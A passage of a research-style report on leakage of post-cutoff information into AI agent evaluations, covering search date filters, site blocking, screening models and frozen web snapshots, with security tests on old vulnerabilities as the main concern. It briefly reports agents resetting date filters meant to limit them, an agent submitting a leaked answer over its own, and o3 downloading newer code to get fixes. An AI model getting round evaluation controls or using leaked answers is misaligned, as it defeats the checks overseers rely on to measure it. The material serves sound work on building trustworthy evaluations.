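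Late papers have little effect on the overlap score, so the instruction could remove a third of an agent's sources and barely change the result. Suppose a review lists 100 papers and an agent cites 30, of which five match. The two lists contain 125 different papers, so the score is 5/125, or 4%. If ten of the 25 that didn't match were too recent and the agent dropped them all, the score would be 5/115, or about 4.3%.

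Guo and colleagues also checked the reports against true-or-false statements about the original papers. With the date limit, accuracy fell from 62.69% to 58.59% on the tasks with one target paper and rose from 57.19% to 60.22% on the reviews. If later papers had been supplying answers and the limit had blocked them, accuracy should have fallen on both types of task. But the baseline figures match those Guo and colleagues give elsewhere for a subset of 20 tasks, so the comparison probably covers about ten tasks of each type. Differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

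A better test would count how many papers published after the cutoff the agent opened with and without the date-limit instruction. If it opened few in both cases, there was little leakage to prevent. If it opened many in both, it ignored the instruction. If the number fell sharply but the score stayed the same, the instruction worked, but the later papers had not been improving the score.

Even if there was little leakage in ADRA-Bank, the result would not apply to tests involving vulnerabilities. ADRA-Bank lets agents read the original paper and rewards them for finding it, so a later paper that summarises the findings adds little. In a zero-day test, a single page published after the cutoff can supply the whole answer.

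### Reading a page before rejecting it

Suppose the institute in the earlier example tells its agent to use nothing published after February, and the agent tries to comply. It searches for the image library's name and "memory error". The search tool returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and one title reads "Fix crash on very short colour sections". Before opening any page, the agent already has the flaw's rough location.

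Other results look harmless until the agent opens them. A page may have no date, or give it only at the bottom. It may also have a publication date from before the cutoff but contain text added afterward, as the EntryBleed record does. The tool usually returns the page's text in one piece, so the model receives the date and the post-cutoff information together.

Once an agent has read a page, the text stays in the model's context and can influence every later step unless the harness removes it. The agent can write that it will disregard the page, but it can't undo having read it. It now has to ignore the information rather than avoid searching for it, and models follow instructions to ignore information less reliably when it affects them indirectly. The experiments on ignoring later events tested facts learned in training, and a page the model has just read might be easier or harder to ignore.

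Deliberately avoiding the function named in the advisory doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent may then miss a flaw that it would have found in February. To comply fully, it would have to examine the function exactly when it would have without the advisory, and it can't know when that would have been.

A cooperative agent can still reduce its exposure by leaving CVE numbers out of its searches, preferring older documentation and skipping results dated after the cutoff. Skipping results by date depends on the search engine showing the right date. To keep all text published after the cutoff away from the agent, the evaluator needs something outside the agent to check each result, including its title, before the model receives any of it.

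## Why do search-engine date filters let later information through?

The easiest control to place outside the agent is a date filter, a search setting meant to return only pages from before a given date. On Google, adding "before:2022-12-16" to a query is meant to remove every page from that day onward, so that an agent investigating EntryBleed sees the web as it was before Liu's message. The filter can let later information through because the search engine gives each page a single date, even though the page may contain text that is years newer.

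### The date that the filter checks

Web pages have no official date. Many show none, others show several, and site owners can also put publication and modification dates in hidden labels for search engines. Google (2019) explained that it estimates when a page was "published or significantly updated" from several such clues, because any single clue can be wrong. Google's guide for site owners gives nearly the same description of the date shown beside a search result, and the date filter probably relies on a similar estimate.

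The estimate can therefore be the date a page was published or the date it was updated. A page published in 2021 and rewritten in 2023 passes a 2022 cutoff only if Google uses the publication date. Google can also pick a date that has nothing to do with the page. It advised site owners with this problem to remove other dates from the page, such as those next to related stories. Google also warns users that some sites give no dates and others don't mark their updates. The "before:" operator was still officially in a test phase six years after its launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before*.

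Even when a page's date is correct and the filter works as intended, later information can get through because pages can be updated after they are created. Search Engine Journal describes a search limited to pages from before 2020 that returned IMDb's page for *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, a film from 2021. IMDb had created the page in late 2019, when the film had no title, and filled it in later.

Filters can also stop working. In August 2026, Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026) reported that Google's time-filter menu returned pages from random dates on every account and device its writer tried. The typed operators reportedly still worked. Android Authority's *Google Search patches bug that broke time filters* (2026) reported that Google fixed the menu within days and didn't explain the cause. An evaluator relying on the menu that week would have had almost no control over dates,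 and might not have noticed without checking the results.

### Date settings in agents' search tools

Agents usually search through a tool that a company offers to developers, and each tool has its own settings. The table relies on documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Web search tool*), Google, Microsoft, Brave, Tavily and Valyu (*Filter by date*). The Perplexity entry is based on a description by TanStack, which makes software for connecting to Perplexity's tool. The Microsoft entry dates from 2025 and the Brave entry from 2024, so those settings may have changed.

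| Search tool | Date setting | Date that the setting uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None listed | |
| Anthropic | None listed | |
| Google Search for Gemini | Time range | Not stated |
| Microsoft (Bing) | "Freshness" | When Bing discovered the page |
| Brave | "Freshness" | When Brave discovered the page |
| Tavily | Start and end dates | Published or last updated |
| Perplexity | Before and after dates | Not stated |
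| Valyu | Start and end dates | Published |

With OpenAI's or Anthropic's search tool, an evaluator has to put the cutoff in the prompt or screen the results separately. OpenAI offers a setting that limits the agent to stored pages instead of the live web, but the evaluator can't choose the date of the stored copies, which may be only days old.

A search engine can't discover a page before it is published, so the discovery date is a conservative estimate of when the page first appeared. It doesn't show whether the page was edited later. Tavily's setting is harder to interpret because an evaluator can't tell which of the two dates determined whether a page got through. Valyu warns customers that a page from before the cutoff may contain text written afterwards, and offers a separate mode for searching stored copies.

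Some settings with similar names do something else. Exa, another search company, has a "content freshness" setting that controls how old its copy of a page may be. A strict value makes Exa fetch the page again, but a test with a cutoff needs a copy from before the cutoff. Exa still has older filters for the date it collected a page, but it has marked them as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using them.

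A date filter can also let later information through if the agent is able to change the date. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in missing words in scientific abstracts using a Google search tool with an adjustable end date. The agents tended to reset the date, so the researchers added an instruction forbidding it. Having the harness add the date to every search would be safer, because the agent couldn't change it.

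### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how much later information gets past date filters. They worked on forecasting, where researchers face a similar problem. To test a forecasting system without waiting years for results, researchers ask it about past events and try to limit it to what people knew when the question was new.

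The audit began with 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their outcomes became known between 2021 and 2025. One, opened in November 2021, was whether another state would join NATO before 2024. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. El Lahib and colleagues ran them with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and downloaded about 100 of the resulting pages per question. They collected 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

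A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then checked each page for information from after the cutoff and scored how much that information revealed about the answer. The examples below come from the grading instructions and use an invented question about whether countries X and Y will ratify a certain treaty by 2024. The last two columns give the share of real questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

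| Score | What the later information gives away | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | A "Copyright 2024" notice | | |
| 1 | Something on the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major signal | X's parliament introduced a bill to ratify | 71.0% | 81.2% |
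| 4 | The answer | X ratified, and Y isn't eligible to | 41.0% | 54.8% |

After date filtering, 33.2% of Google results and 34.5% of DuckDuckGo results still contained later information. These figures include pages where the later information was irrelevant, such as a copyright notice, so the share of pages that would have helped a forecaster was far below a third.

The percentages for questions, by contrast, may overstate the risk to a single agent, because a question counts even if only one of its hundred pages contains later information. El Lahib and colleagues looked more closely at 93 questions that each had at least one page with the answer, and found an average of 2.6 such pages per question. An agent that opened ten of the hundred pages at random would find the answer at most about a quarter of the time. But real agents pick the results that look most useful, and a page that contains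 the answer often looks very useful.

Leakage was higher for older cutoffs. For questions opened in 2021 and 2022, between 46% and 48% of the pages contained later information. The share fell to 34.5% on Google and 31.4% on DuckDuckGo for 2023, and to 26.6% and 27.7% for 2025 (there were no questions from 2024). This is probably because site owners have had longer to edit the older pages, although the questions also differed from year to year. More than half of the Google pages belonged to 2025 questions, so the overall figure of a third is too low for a test with a cutoff several years back. EntryBleed, with a cutoff in December 2022, would fall in the 2021 and 2022 group, where almost half of the pages contained later information.

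### What the leaked pages did to the forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues then tested whether the leaked pages improved forecasts. They asked gpt-oss-120b for the probability of "yes" on each of the 93 questions, which all opened in 2025 and had a yes-or-no answer. They graded its forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

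| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Dozens of clean pages made almost no difference, but about five strongly leaking pages cut the mean score, where lower is better, by more than half. On the median question, the model gave the true outcome a probability of about 70% with no pages and about 88% with strongly leaking pages. The mean scores are much worse than the medians because a few confident mistakes add a lot to an average of squared errors.

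The model did slightly worse with only the answer pages than when it also had the pages scored 3. El Lahib and colleagues think the extra pages confirmed the answer and kept the model from misreading a single source, but a gap of 0.02 on 93 questions could also be due to chance.

The prompt gave the date on which the forecasting period began and stated that the conditions for a "yes" had "not yet been satisfied", but the model still used the later pages. Nobody had told it to ignore them, so this does not directly test such an instruction. It suggests, though, that giving a model an earlier date offers little protection once it can read the later pages.

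The improvement applies only to questions for which the search found the answer. The average gain over all 393 questions would almost certainly be smaller, because Google returned no page with the answer for 59% of them.

### How reliable the grading was

Two people graded 134 of the pages to check the model's scores. With scores 0 and 1 merged, which both mean a page gives no useful help, the model's score matched theirs exactly on 76.1% of the pages. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The researchers had also used these pages to test their grading instructions while improving them, so agreement on new pages may be lower.

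A low error rate per page can still produce a high error rate per question. Suppose the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200. With about 99 pages per question, roughly 39% of questions would have at least one false 4, close to the 41% found on Google. The human check can't rule this out, because the researchers chose a sample with at least 19 pages at each score, so it had far more answer pages than an ordinary set of results.

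However, scattered errors would seldom put several false 4s on the same question, and the 93 questions averaged 2.6 of them. The pages also improved the forecasts a great deal, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grading model knew each outcome and may have given high scores to pages that merely pointed the right way. The same model made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page in the same way both times. The 41% may well be somewhat too high, but the basic finding doesn't depend on it, since anyone can open the pages that El Lahib and colleagues list and read the later information.

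The audit would also miss some leaks because the grading model saw only selected passages of very long pages and the researchers did not follow links from the search results.

### How newer text gets onto older pages

El Lahib and colleagues identify four ways later information got through. All four can affect searches about software, although most of the software examples below are inferences from how such pages work, not cases from the audit.

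The simplest reason is that someone updates the page after it is first published. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile tests, the filter returned a database of launches that CSIS, a research institute, had first published in 2017. CSIS had kept adding to it, and by the time of the audit it covered launches through 2023.

Software projects have many pages of this type. A changelog, the running list of what each version changed, often stays at one address for the life of a project. If the image library's changelog began in 2015, a filter could easily admit it to a test with a February cutoff, even though its top line describes the March fix. A public bug report can be even more revealing because the whole page is about the flaw being tested. Someone might report an odd crash in January, and a maintainer might add a link to the patch in March, but the page would still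 count as a January page. An entry for a reserved CVE number resembles the IMDb page because it can exist for months before anyone adds a description. Advisories change too, as the additions to the EntryBleed record showed.

Updates can also remove information that the agent should see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many financial databases no longer have the original numbers. Something similar would happen if a security blogger deleted a mistaken claim like Project Zero's about the Linux defence.

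Later information can also appear outside a page's main text. For the same missile question, the filter returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a December 2023 launch, which answered the question. Paleka and colleagues point out that comments and advertisements can leak later information in the same way.

On a software site, the equivalent might be a "latest release" box next to an old page. Elastic's *Search API Reference*, which documents an old release of a search product, has a milder version. A notice at the top says that Elastic no longer updates the page and points to the latest documentation. This reveals only that something newer exists. A box that names the newest version could be enough for an agent with a shell to find a fix, since the agent could download that version and compare it with the old one. In CAISI's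 tests, OpenAI's o3 obtained fixes by downloading newer code. On a security news site, a list of popular stories could include a headline that names the flaw.

Sometimes the date on a page is wrong. For the NATO question, the filter returned a Council on Foreign Relations page about candidates in the 2020 US election. Its "last updated" date was in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Checking the date printed on the page would not have caught this. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result had a publication date of 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

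Code commits could cause the same problem even if the website made no mistake. The image library's maintainers wrote the commit with the official patch in February but uploaded it in March. If a search engine used the February date on the commit, a filter set to the end of February would let the patch through.

The fourth way is harder to spot because the clue is what a page omits. One question, from October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter let through a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025, which listed no such war in the relevant years, so a reader could infer that the answer was no. The page's address contains "2025/06", which suggests that the engine had also misdated it by several years. El Lahib and colleagues never scored an omission above 3, because even a thorough page can leave something out.

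Omissions from later pages probably matter less for vulnerabilities. A current list of a library's known flaws might include none in a certain component, so an agent could reasonably look elsewhere. If the newest manual no longer describes a feature that the old one explained in detail, the agent might guess that the maintainers removed it for safety. These clues could influence where an agent looks first, but they would rarely reveal what the flaw is.

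### Old pages in today's order

Even if every result really predated the cutoff, the order of the results could still reflect later events. Google's date filter removes pages by date, and today's system ranks the rest. Google's John Mueller confirmed, according to Search Engine Roundtable, that the filter doesn't restore the rankings of the period.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that date with politics before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only in the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues present it as a strong hypothesis that later events affect how the search engine ranks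 older pages. The evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody has the rankings from those years to compare, and the institute may already have ranked fairly high.

Search rankings that reflect later events could give an agent a useful hint about a vulnerability. Suppose a developer wrote to a mailing list in 2019 that the image library's handling of short colour sections looked fragile, and nobody replied. After the March disclosure, several write-ups link to that message, and a search engine moves it from the tenth page of results to the first. An agent tested with a February cutoff would then find the warning immediately. The message belongs in the test because it was public in February, but an agent actually searching in February would probably never have reached it. Checking the page for later information wouldn't catch this, because the page contains none.

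### Would searches about vulnerabilities leak more?

The audit concerns forecasting, so its percentages can't be applied directly to vulnerabilities. Searches about vulnerabilities may leak less. Thousands of pages discuss a war or an election, while a typical flaw may have a commit, an advisory and a few copies of its database record. Many of the most revealing pages are also new. A filter with a February cutoff should exclude an advisory published in March at its own address with a clear date.

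Software maintainers constantly update existing pages, whereas most news articles change little after the first few days. Changelogs, manuals, bug reports and database records all gain new material while keeping the same URLs, and an agent would normally consult these pages. Security tests also tend to use flaws that are months or years old, and the audit found the most leakage at the oldest cutoffs.

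El Lahib and colleagues chose their queries in advance and stopped at the search results, but an agent can follow up on what it reads. From a changelog line about "short colour sections", it can search for that phrase, open the links it finds, and reach the patch in two or three steps. A filter on search results also has no effect on pages that the agent downloads through the shell.

A leaked outcome settles a forecasting question, but an agent that finds a description of a flaw still has work to do, as GPT-4.1's results on CyberGym showed. A published exploit would help the agent far more than a description. A forecaster can also be right by guessing, but it is almost impossible to write a working exploit that way.

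The share of pages with later information could thus be higher or lower than a third. A persistent agent is probably more likely to reach a decisive page than the forecasting figures suggest if the flaw is well documented and in popular software, and less likely if it is an obscure crash that the maintainers fixed without comment. Evaluators could measure this by running agents' real queries for a set of old CVEs, with each cutoff set just before the first public trace of the flaw, and following the links. They could grade the pages on a similar scale, from a changelog entry that names the faulty component up to a working exploit.

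## How much do stricter filters and frozen copies of the web keep out?

A date filter alone can leave text from after the cutoff in about a third of search results, so some evaluators add stricter controls, such as blocking sites that carry the answers, having a second model check each result before the agent reads it, or replacing the live web with stored pages. Stricter methods keep out more of the later text, but also more of what the agent should be able to read.

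### Blocking the sites that carry the answers

Some search tools accept a list of sites to exclude. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three search agents from Perplexity. The agents answered questions from three public tests: Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in over a hundred subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Users had uploaded copies of all three, with the answers, to Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share datasets.

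The agents retrieved one of these copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA, and about 1% of those in SimpleQA. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset, and submitted that instead. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again, accuracy on them fell by about 15%.

The block lowered overall scores only modestly because it affected few questions. If the 15% means percentage points, the total for Humanity's Last Exam would fall by about half a point. A test built on old vulnerabilities is much more exposed to leaked answers, since nearly every task may have a published fix.

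Blocking one site left other sources of leaked information available. In a separate run, Han and colleagues set a date filter to the day before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, so later pages had probably been helping, although some of that help may have been legitimate. The 3% figure is a minimum, because the researchers counted a copy only if its address contained "huggingface" and the name of the test. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam had required users to request access to their own upload, but other users then posted open copies.

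Answers to medical exam questions leak far more often. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* found that the agent Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to 24% of 2,089 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Exam-preparation sites, forums and question banks copy such questions freely. One leaked answer came from Chegg, a homework-help site, so blocking Hugging Face would not have stopped it.

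In the same study, Google's Gemini Deep Research answered 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, it visited a page with both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it can't have needed most of those pages. Tongyi depended much more on retrieved answers. On the Indian questions, its accuracy rose from 19% just before it retrieved an answer to 79% just after (a step without an answer counted as wrong). An agent looking for a flaw disclosed after its knowledge cutoff is more like Tongyi, because it has no memorised answer.

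Restricting an agent to a few trusted sources keeps it from the answers only if those sources don't contain them. Valyu's research agent visited no answer pages for the 100 US exam questions, perhaps because it draws on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. On questions written from PubMed papers, the leakage rate was 78%.

### Why fixes are harder to block

A project's website often holds the patch alongside the source code, the manual and the older bug reports. If the image library in the earlier example is on GitHub, blocking GitHub would hide the March fix, but it would also remove most of what the agent should read.

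Blocking only the page with the patch isn't enough, because fixes spread quickly to other sites. Other developers keep full copies of the repository, Linux distributions add the patch to their own packages, and package registries offer the repaired version for download. Advisories spread too. The EntryBleed record has copies or equivalents at the NVD, OpenCVE, INCIBE, ICS-CSIRT, OSV and Debian, which would all remain accessible if an evaluator blocked only the official CVE site.

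An evaluator can search for copies of an exam question by its wording, but a description of a fix is harder to recognise because a single sentence can reveal the fix. For example, a forum post that recommends checking the length of the colour section before reading it contains no CVE number and none of the patch's code, but an agent can learn from it where the flaw is and what causes it.

Blocking is still worth doing because it takes little effort and removes the most obvious sources. Han and colleagues recommend combining it with other filters and log checks.

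### Screening each result with a second model

A second language model can judge pages by their content, wherever they come from. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds such a check after Brave's date filter, even though it calls the filter "quite reliable".

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, describe a system of this kind in detail. They tested it on 300 forecasting questions with outcomes dated from March to September 2026. It works as follows:

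1. The harness compares the dates. A model gets a question only if its knowledge cutoff is no later than the information cutoff, which is the day before the recorded outcome.
2. The agent writes a search query, and the harness adds the date limit.
3. Tavily's search tool returns up to five results.
4. A small, cheap model reads each result's title, address, publication date and text. It knows the cutoff but not the question or the answer. Its instructions are to drop any result that mentions an event, a plan or a prediction tied to a later date, and to drop a result if it is unsure.
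5. The harness deletes each dropped result completely, including the title and address, and doesn't replace it. It also deletes a result if the second model fails to return a valid verdict.
6. The agent receives whatever is left. It can search up to four times per question.

If the second model drops every result, the harness also deletes Tavily's summary, which could repeat information from the dropped pages.

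Ma and colleagues have good reason to hide the answer from the second model, because a filter with access to the answer can remove a prediction just for being correct. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a filter that has the answer when it screens search results and opened pages. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, report that this filter withheld a forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome, although the forecast had appeared two days before the announcement. In a vulnerability test, a filter with access to details of the flaw might remove the developer's 2019 warning about short colour sections for the same reason.

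But a filter without a description of the flaw has trouble with undated pages. The forum post about checking the length mentions no event or date, so the second model may let it through. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss information when its timing is only implicit. News usually comes with dates, but code and technical explanations often don't, so the method will probably miss more in a vulnerability test than it did in forecasting.

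An evaluator could reduce this problem with two checks. A model that knows the flaw would first mark every page that seems to describe it. Another model or a person would then date each marked page and withhold only those published after the cutoff. The agent could still read the 2019 warning but not the forum post. Nobody seems to have tested this on vulnerabilities, and it would still fail for pages that nobody can date.

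### What the OracleProto audit found

Ma and colleagues then measured residual leakage, the share of results that still contained information from after the cutoff once filtered. In a random sample of 10,000 results that the second model had kept, GPT 6.1 Sol, a stronger model, flagged 137 (1.37%) as stating a fact about something that happened after the cutoff. People checked all 137 and agreed. They also checked 1,000 of the results that GPT 6.1 Sol had not flagged and found no leaks.

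The human check leaves a little uncertainty. If 1,000 randomly chosen results contain no leaks, the true rate among such results could still be about 0.3%. The full sample could then contain up to 30 missed leaks, which would raise the overall rate to about 1.7%.

Ma and colleagues did not measure how often the same results leaked before filtering, so how much the second model reduced leakage is unknown. Their figure of 1.37% is not directly comparable with the third found by El Lahib and colleagues, whose audit used other search engines, full web pages and mostly older cutoffs. Both audits also counted later facts unrelated to the question, so fewer than 1.37% of the results would have helped the agent.

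Two errors in the logs are of kinds that the leakage rate doesn't measure. In one, an agent was trying to predict the nominees for a Hugo Award, a science-fiction prize, with a cutoff of 15 April 2026. The second model removed a page from September 2025 because it judged that date to be later than April 2026. The agent searched four times but mostly got pages about the nomination rules. Mistakes like this make an agent look less capable than it is, and an audit of kept results will never find them.

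In the other case, the question was which three drivers would finish on the podium at the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded outcome date was 8 June, so the harness allowed pages up to and including 7 June. But a report published on 7 June already named the top three. GPT-5.3 Codex found it at a low reasoning setting and was right in all three attempts. At its default setting, it didn't search and was wrong all three times.

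The second model made no mistake in the Monaco case. The report fell within the period it had been told to allow, but the outcome date was wrong. A vulnerability test that relied on CVE publication dates would have the same problem on a larger scale, as the EntryBleed case showed.

### From one result to a whole run

An agent may read many results, so its chance of encountering a leak can be much higher than the leakage rate of 1.37% per result. If each result leaks independently with probability p, the chance that n results are all clean is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

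| Results the agent reads | Chance of at least one leak at 1.37% per result | At 0.05% per result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 75% | 5% |
| 300 | 98% | 14% |

In OracleProto, an agent could request at most 20 results per attempt and usually received six to eight after filtering. By the formula, about one attempt in ten would have contained a leak. Agents with more freedom read much more. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical agent sees 50 to 300 search extracts per question and reads 5 to 20 pages in full. An agent that examines a codebase for hours could easily read as much.

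The formula assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one leaking result doesn't change the chance that the next one leaks. Leaks probably cluster, since a query that finds one late page will often find several. Clustering lowers the chance that a run contains any leak. In the extreme case, all five results of a search leak together or not at all, so 100 results amount to only 20 independent chances. The probability then falls from 75% to 24%, but the runs that do contain a leak contain several.

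Flaws also differ in how much has been written about them. An agent might find information published after the cutoff in almost every run on a famous flaw, but never find any on an obscure crash. An overall average hides this difference, so an evaluator should report the leakage rate for each vulnerability as well as for the whole test.

The rate comes from forecasting questions and may not hold for vulnerabilities. The formula also gives the chance that an agent finds at least some information from after the cutoff, which is higher than the chance that it finds the answer.

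An evaluator who wants to keep the chance of a leak below 5% in a run of 100 results needs a leak rate of about 0.05% per result, or one in 2,000. To confirm that rate, people would have to check about 6,000 randomly chosen results and find no leaks.

### What screening takes away

The second model in OracleProto removed more than half of what the search tool returned. Ma and colleagues measured the effect by giving four models the same 300 questions under three conditions. The scores below are out of 100, and random guessing would score about 34.

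| Model | No search | Date filter and second model | Date filter only | Results kept by second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 42.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 | 40.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 40.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 42.6% |

Adding the second model lowered the scores by 13 to 16 points. The best and worst of the 27 set-ups in the main experiment were only 11 points apart, so the choice of filter can matter more than the choice of model.

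Part of the drop must come from removing leaked outcomes, but part probably comes from removing legitimate pages. The second model was instructed to remove anything about later plans and predictions, even if the page appeared before the cutoff. A schedule published in April for an event in May, for example, is useful to a forecaster and fair to use. Ma and colleagues audited the results that the filter kept but not those it removed, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed to the drop.

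A more careful filter can remove less. Wang, Wang and Deng built FABench, a set of 287 forecasting questions with a cutoff of 1 July 2026. Their harness fetches each page and strips out navigation and advertisements. A second model then removes leftover boxes, such as lists of related articles, so that an old article is not withheld because of a new headline beside it. This model allows plans and forecasts published before the cutoff, and it can search the web to check an unclear date. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages.

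FABench also withholds a page if its timing remains unclear, and Wang, Wang and Deng accept that this loses some legitimate pages. They had the second model review 3,087 pages twice, with less and with more reasoning, and it made the same decision on 95.7% of them. It passed only 14 pages with less reasoning that it counted as leaks with more. This is encouraging, but it measures only the model's consistency, so it can't be compared with the 1.37%, which people checked.

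Withholding every page of unclear date would be a bigger problem in a vulnerability test, because many software manuals and tutorials carry no date. The agent could lose the image library's manual while keeping dated news articles that are much less useful. Giving the second model a list of the library's versions and their release dates would help, because it could then use the version number on a manual page to check that the page was written before the cutoff.

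### Frozen copies of the web

A frozen snapshot removes the need to judge each page, because a page captured before the cutoff can't contain text written after it. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, made RetroSearch, which lets agents search stored pages. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) used it for 89 research tasks. The median number of stored pages per task ranged from about 10,000 to 111,000 across task types. Agents did about as well with the stored pages as on the live web, so a large enough snapshot doesn't have to make research noticeably harder.

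*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) used stored web pages for forecasting. FutureSearch captured tens of thousands of pages for each question when it created the question, so agents can "forecast" the outcome months later from those pages. The second edition, which Liptay and colleagues describe, has 1,417 questions and about 8.7 million different pages. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes the third edition, in which the server applies each question's cutoff, so an agent can't get a later document whatever it asks for. One pass over 1,907 questions costs about $2,000.

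Limiting searches to stored pages doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025, when the questions were written.

RetroSearch may also leak later information through the order of its results. It sends the agent's query to the live Google search engine and drops every page that isn't in the store, so today's Google still ranks the old pages, as it does with a date filter. The developers acknowledge this possible leak, according to Wang, Wang and Deng. The same query can also give different results on different days.

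FABench avoids both problems by ranking its stored pages with BM25, a simple formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. FABench calculates how rare each word is from the stored pages alone, so nothing that happened after the cutoff can affect the ranking.

Simple ranking can make a search agent less accurate. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on very hard factual questions using a different kind of frozen collection, a set of 100,195 documents that stays fixed so that agents can be compared fairly while the web changes. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with a more advanced search method on the same documents. With live Google search it answered 59.9% correctly. An agent with a frozen snapshot can therefore do badly because its search tool is poor, even if the snapshot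 contains every page it needs.

BrowseComp-Plus has a fixed collection of documents but no information cutoff. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported the answer. Then 14 students spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. The researchers also added about 76 distracting documents per question. They kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions and dropped the rest, mostly because o3 gave no usable evidence, a page wouldn't download, or the students couldn't find enough support. The collection deliberately includes the answers, so an evaluator can't use this method for a test that has to leave them out.

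Researchers can also assemble a collection independently of any test. *CORE* (2026) uses one with 553 million documents and asks only questions that can be answered from them. This shows that agents can search a fixed collection thousands of times larger than the one in BrowseComp-Plus.

### How much a snapshot misses

FABench helps show how much agents lose by searching only a snapshot, because it lets them search stored pages, the screened live web, or both. The stored pages include about 20 million captures of news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood just before the cutoff. With the stored pages alone, the eight models improved about four fifths as much as they did with both sources.

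All eight models forecast slightly better with the screened web than with the store, by 0.3 to 1.5 points on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Wang, Wang and Deng think such a small gap means the screened web leaked little. This is reasonable, since frequent leaks of outcomes should have produced a much bigger gap. But some of the gap could still come from leaks, and some from legitimate pages that the store lacked.

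Results differed widely by subject. For finance and economics, the store alone was about as good as both sources together. For technology, health and culture, the average gain was 1.7 to 3.5 points with the store alone and 4.0 to 6.3 with both. Questions in these areas often depend on pages from companies and regulators, which a news archive may not contain.

A news archive would be even less suitable for a vulnerability test, because the agent mainly needs manuals, source code and technical discussions. Public web archives have more of these, but they can be hard to search. *Full-Text and URL Search Over Web Archives* (2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 63% of web archives offered full-text search for at least part of their collections. Without full-text search, an agent usually has to know a page's address to find it.

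An archived page may also mix material from different dates. Archives store a page's text, images and scripts as separate files, and a crawler may collect them on different days. When someone opens the page, the archive combines the copies closest to the requested date, so a page from February could show a "latest release" box from April. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping only the main text file and checking when it was captured, but some pages load most of their text from other files and would come out nearly empty.

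### What a snapshot for security work would need

FutureSearch can collect pages for each forecasting question in advance because it knows the question before the outcome, but an evaluator can't do this for a vulnerability. In February, nobody outside a small circle knew that the image library had a flaw, so nobody had a reason to store pages about it. The snapshot therefore has to come from a broad collection that someone was already making for other purposes, or from sites that keep their own history.

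| Material | Where a dated copy could come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable code and its history | The project's repository | A commit may have a date weeks before its upload |
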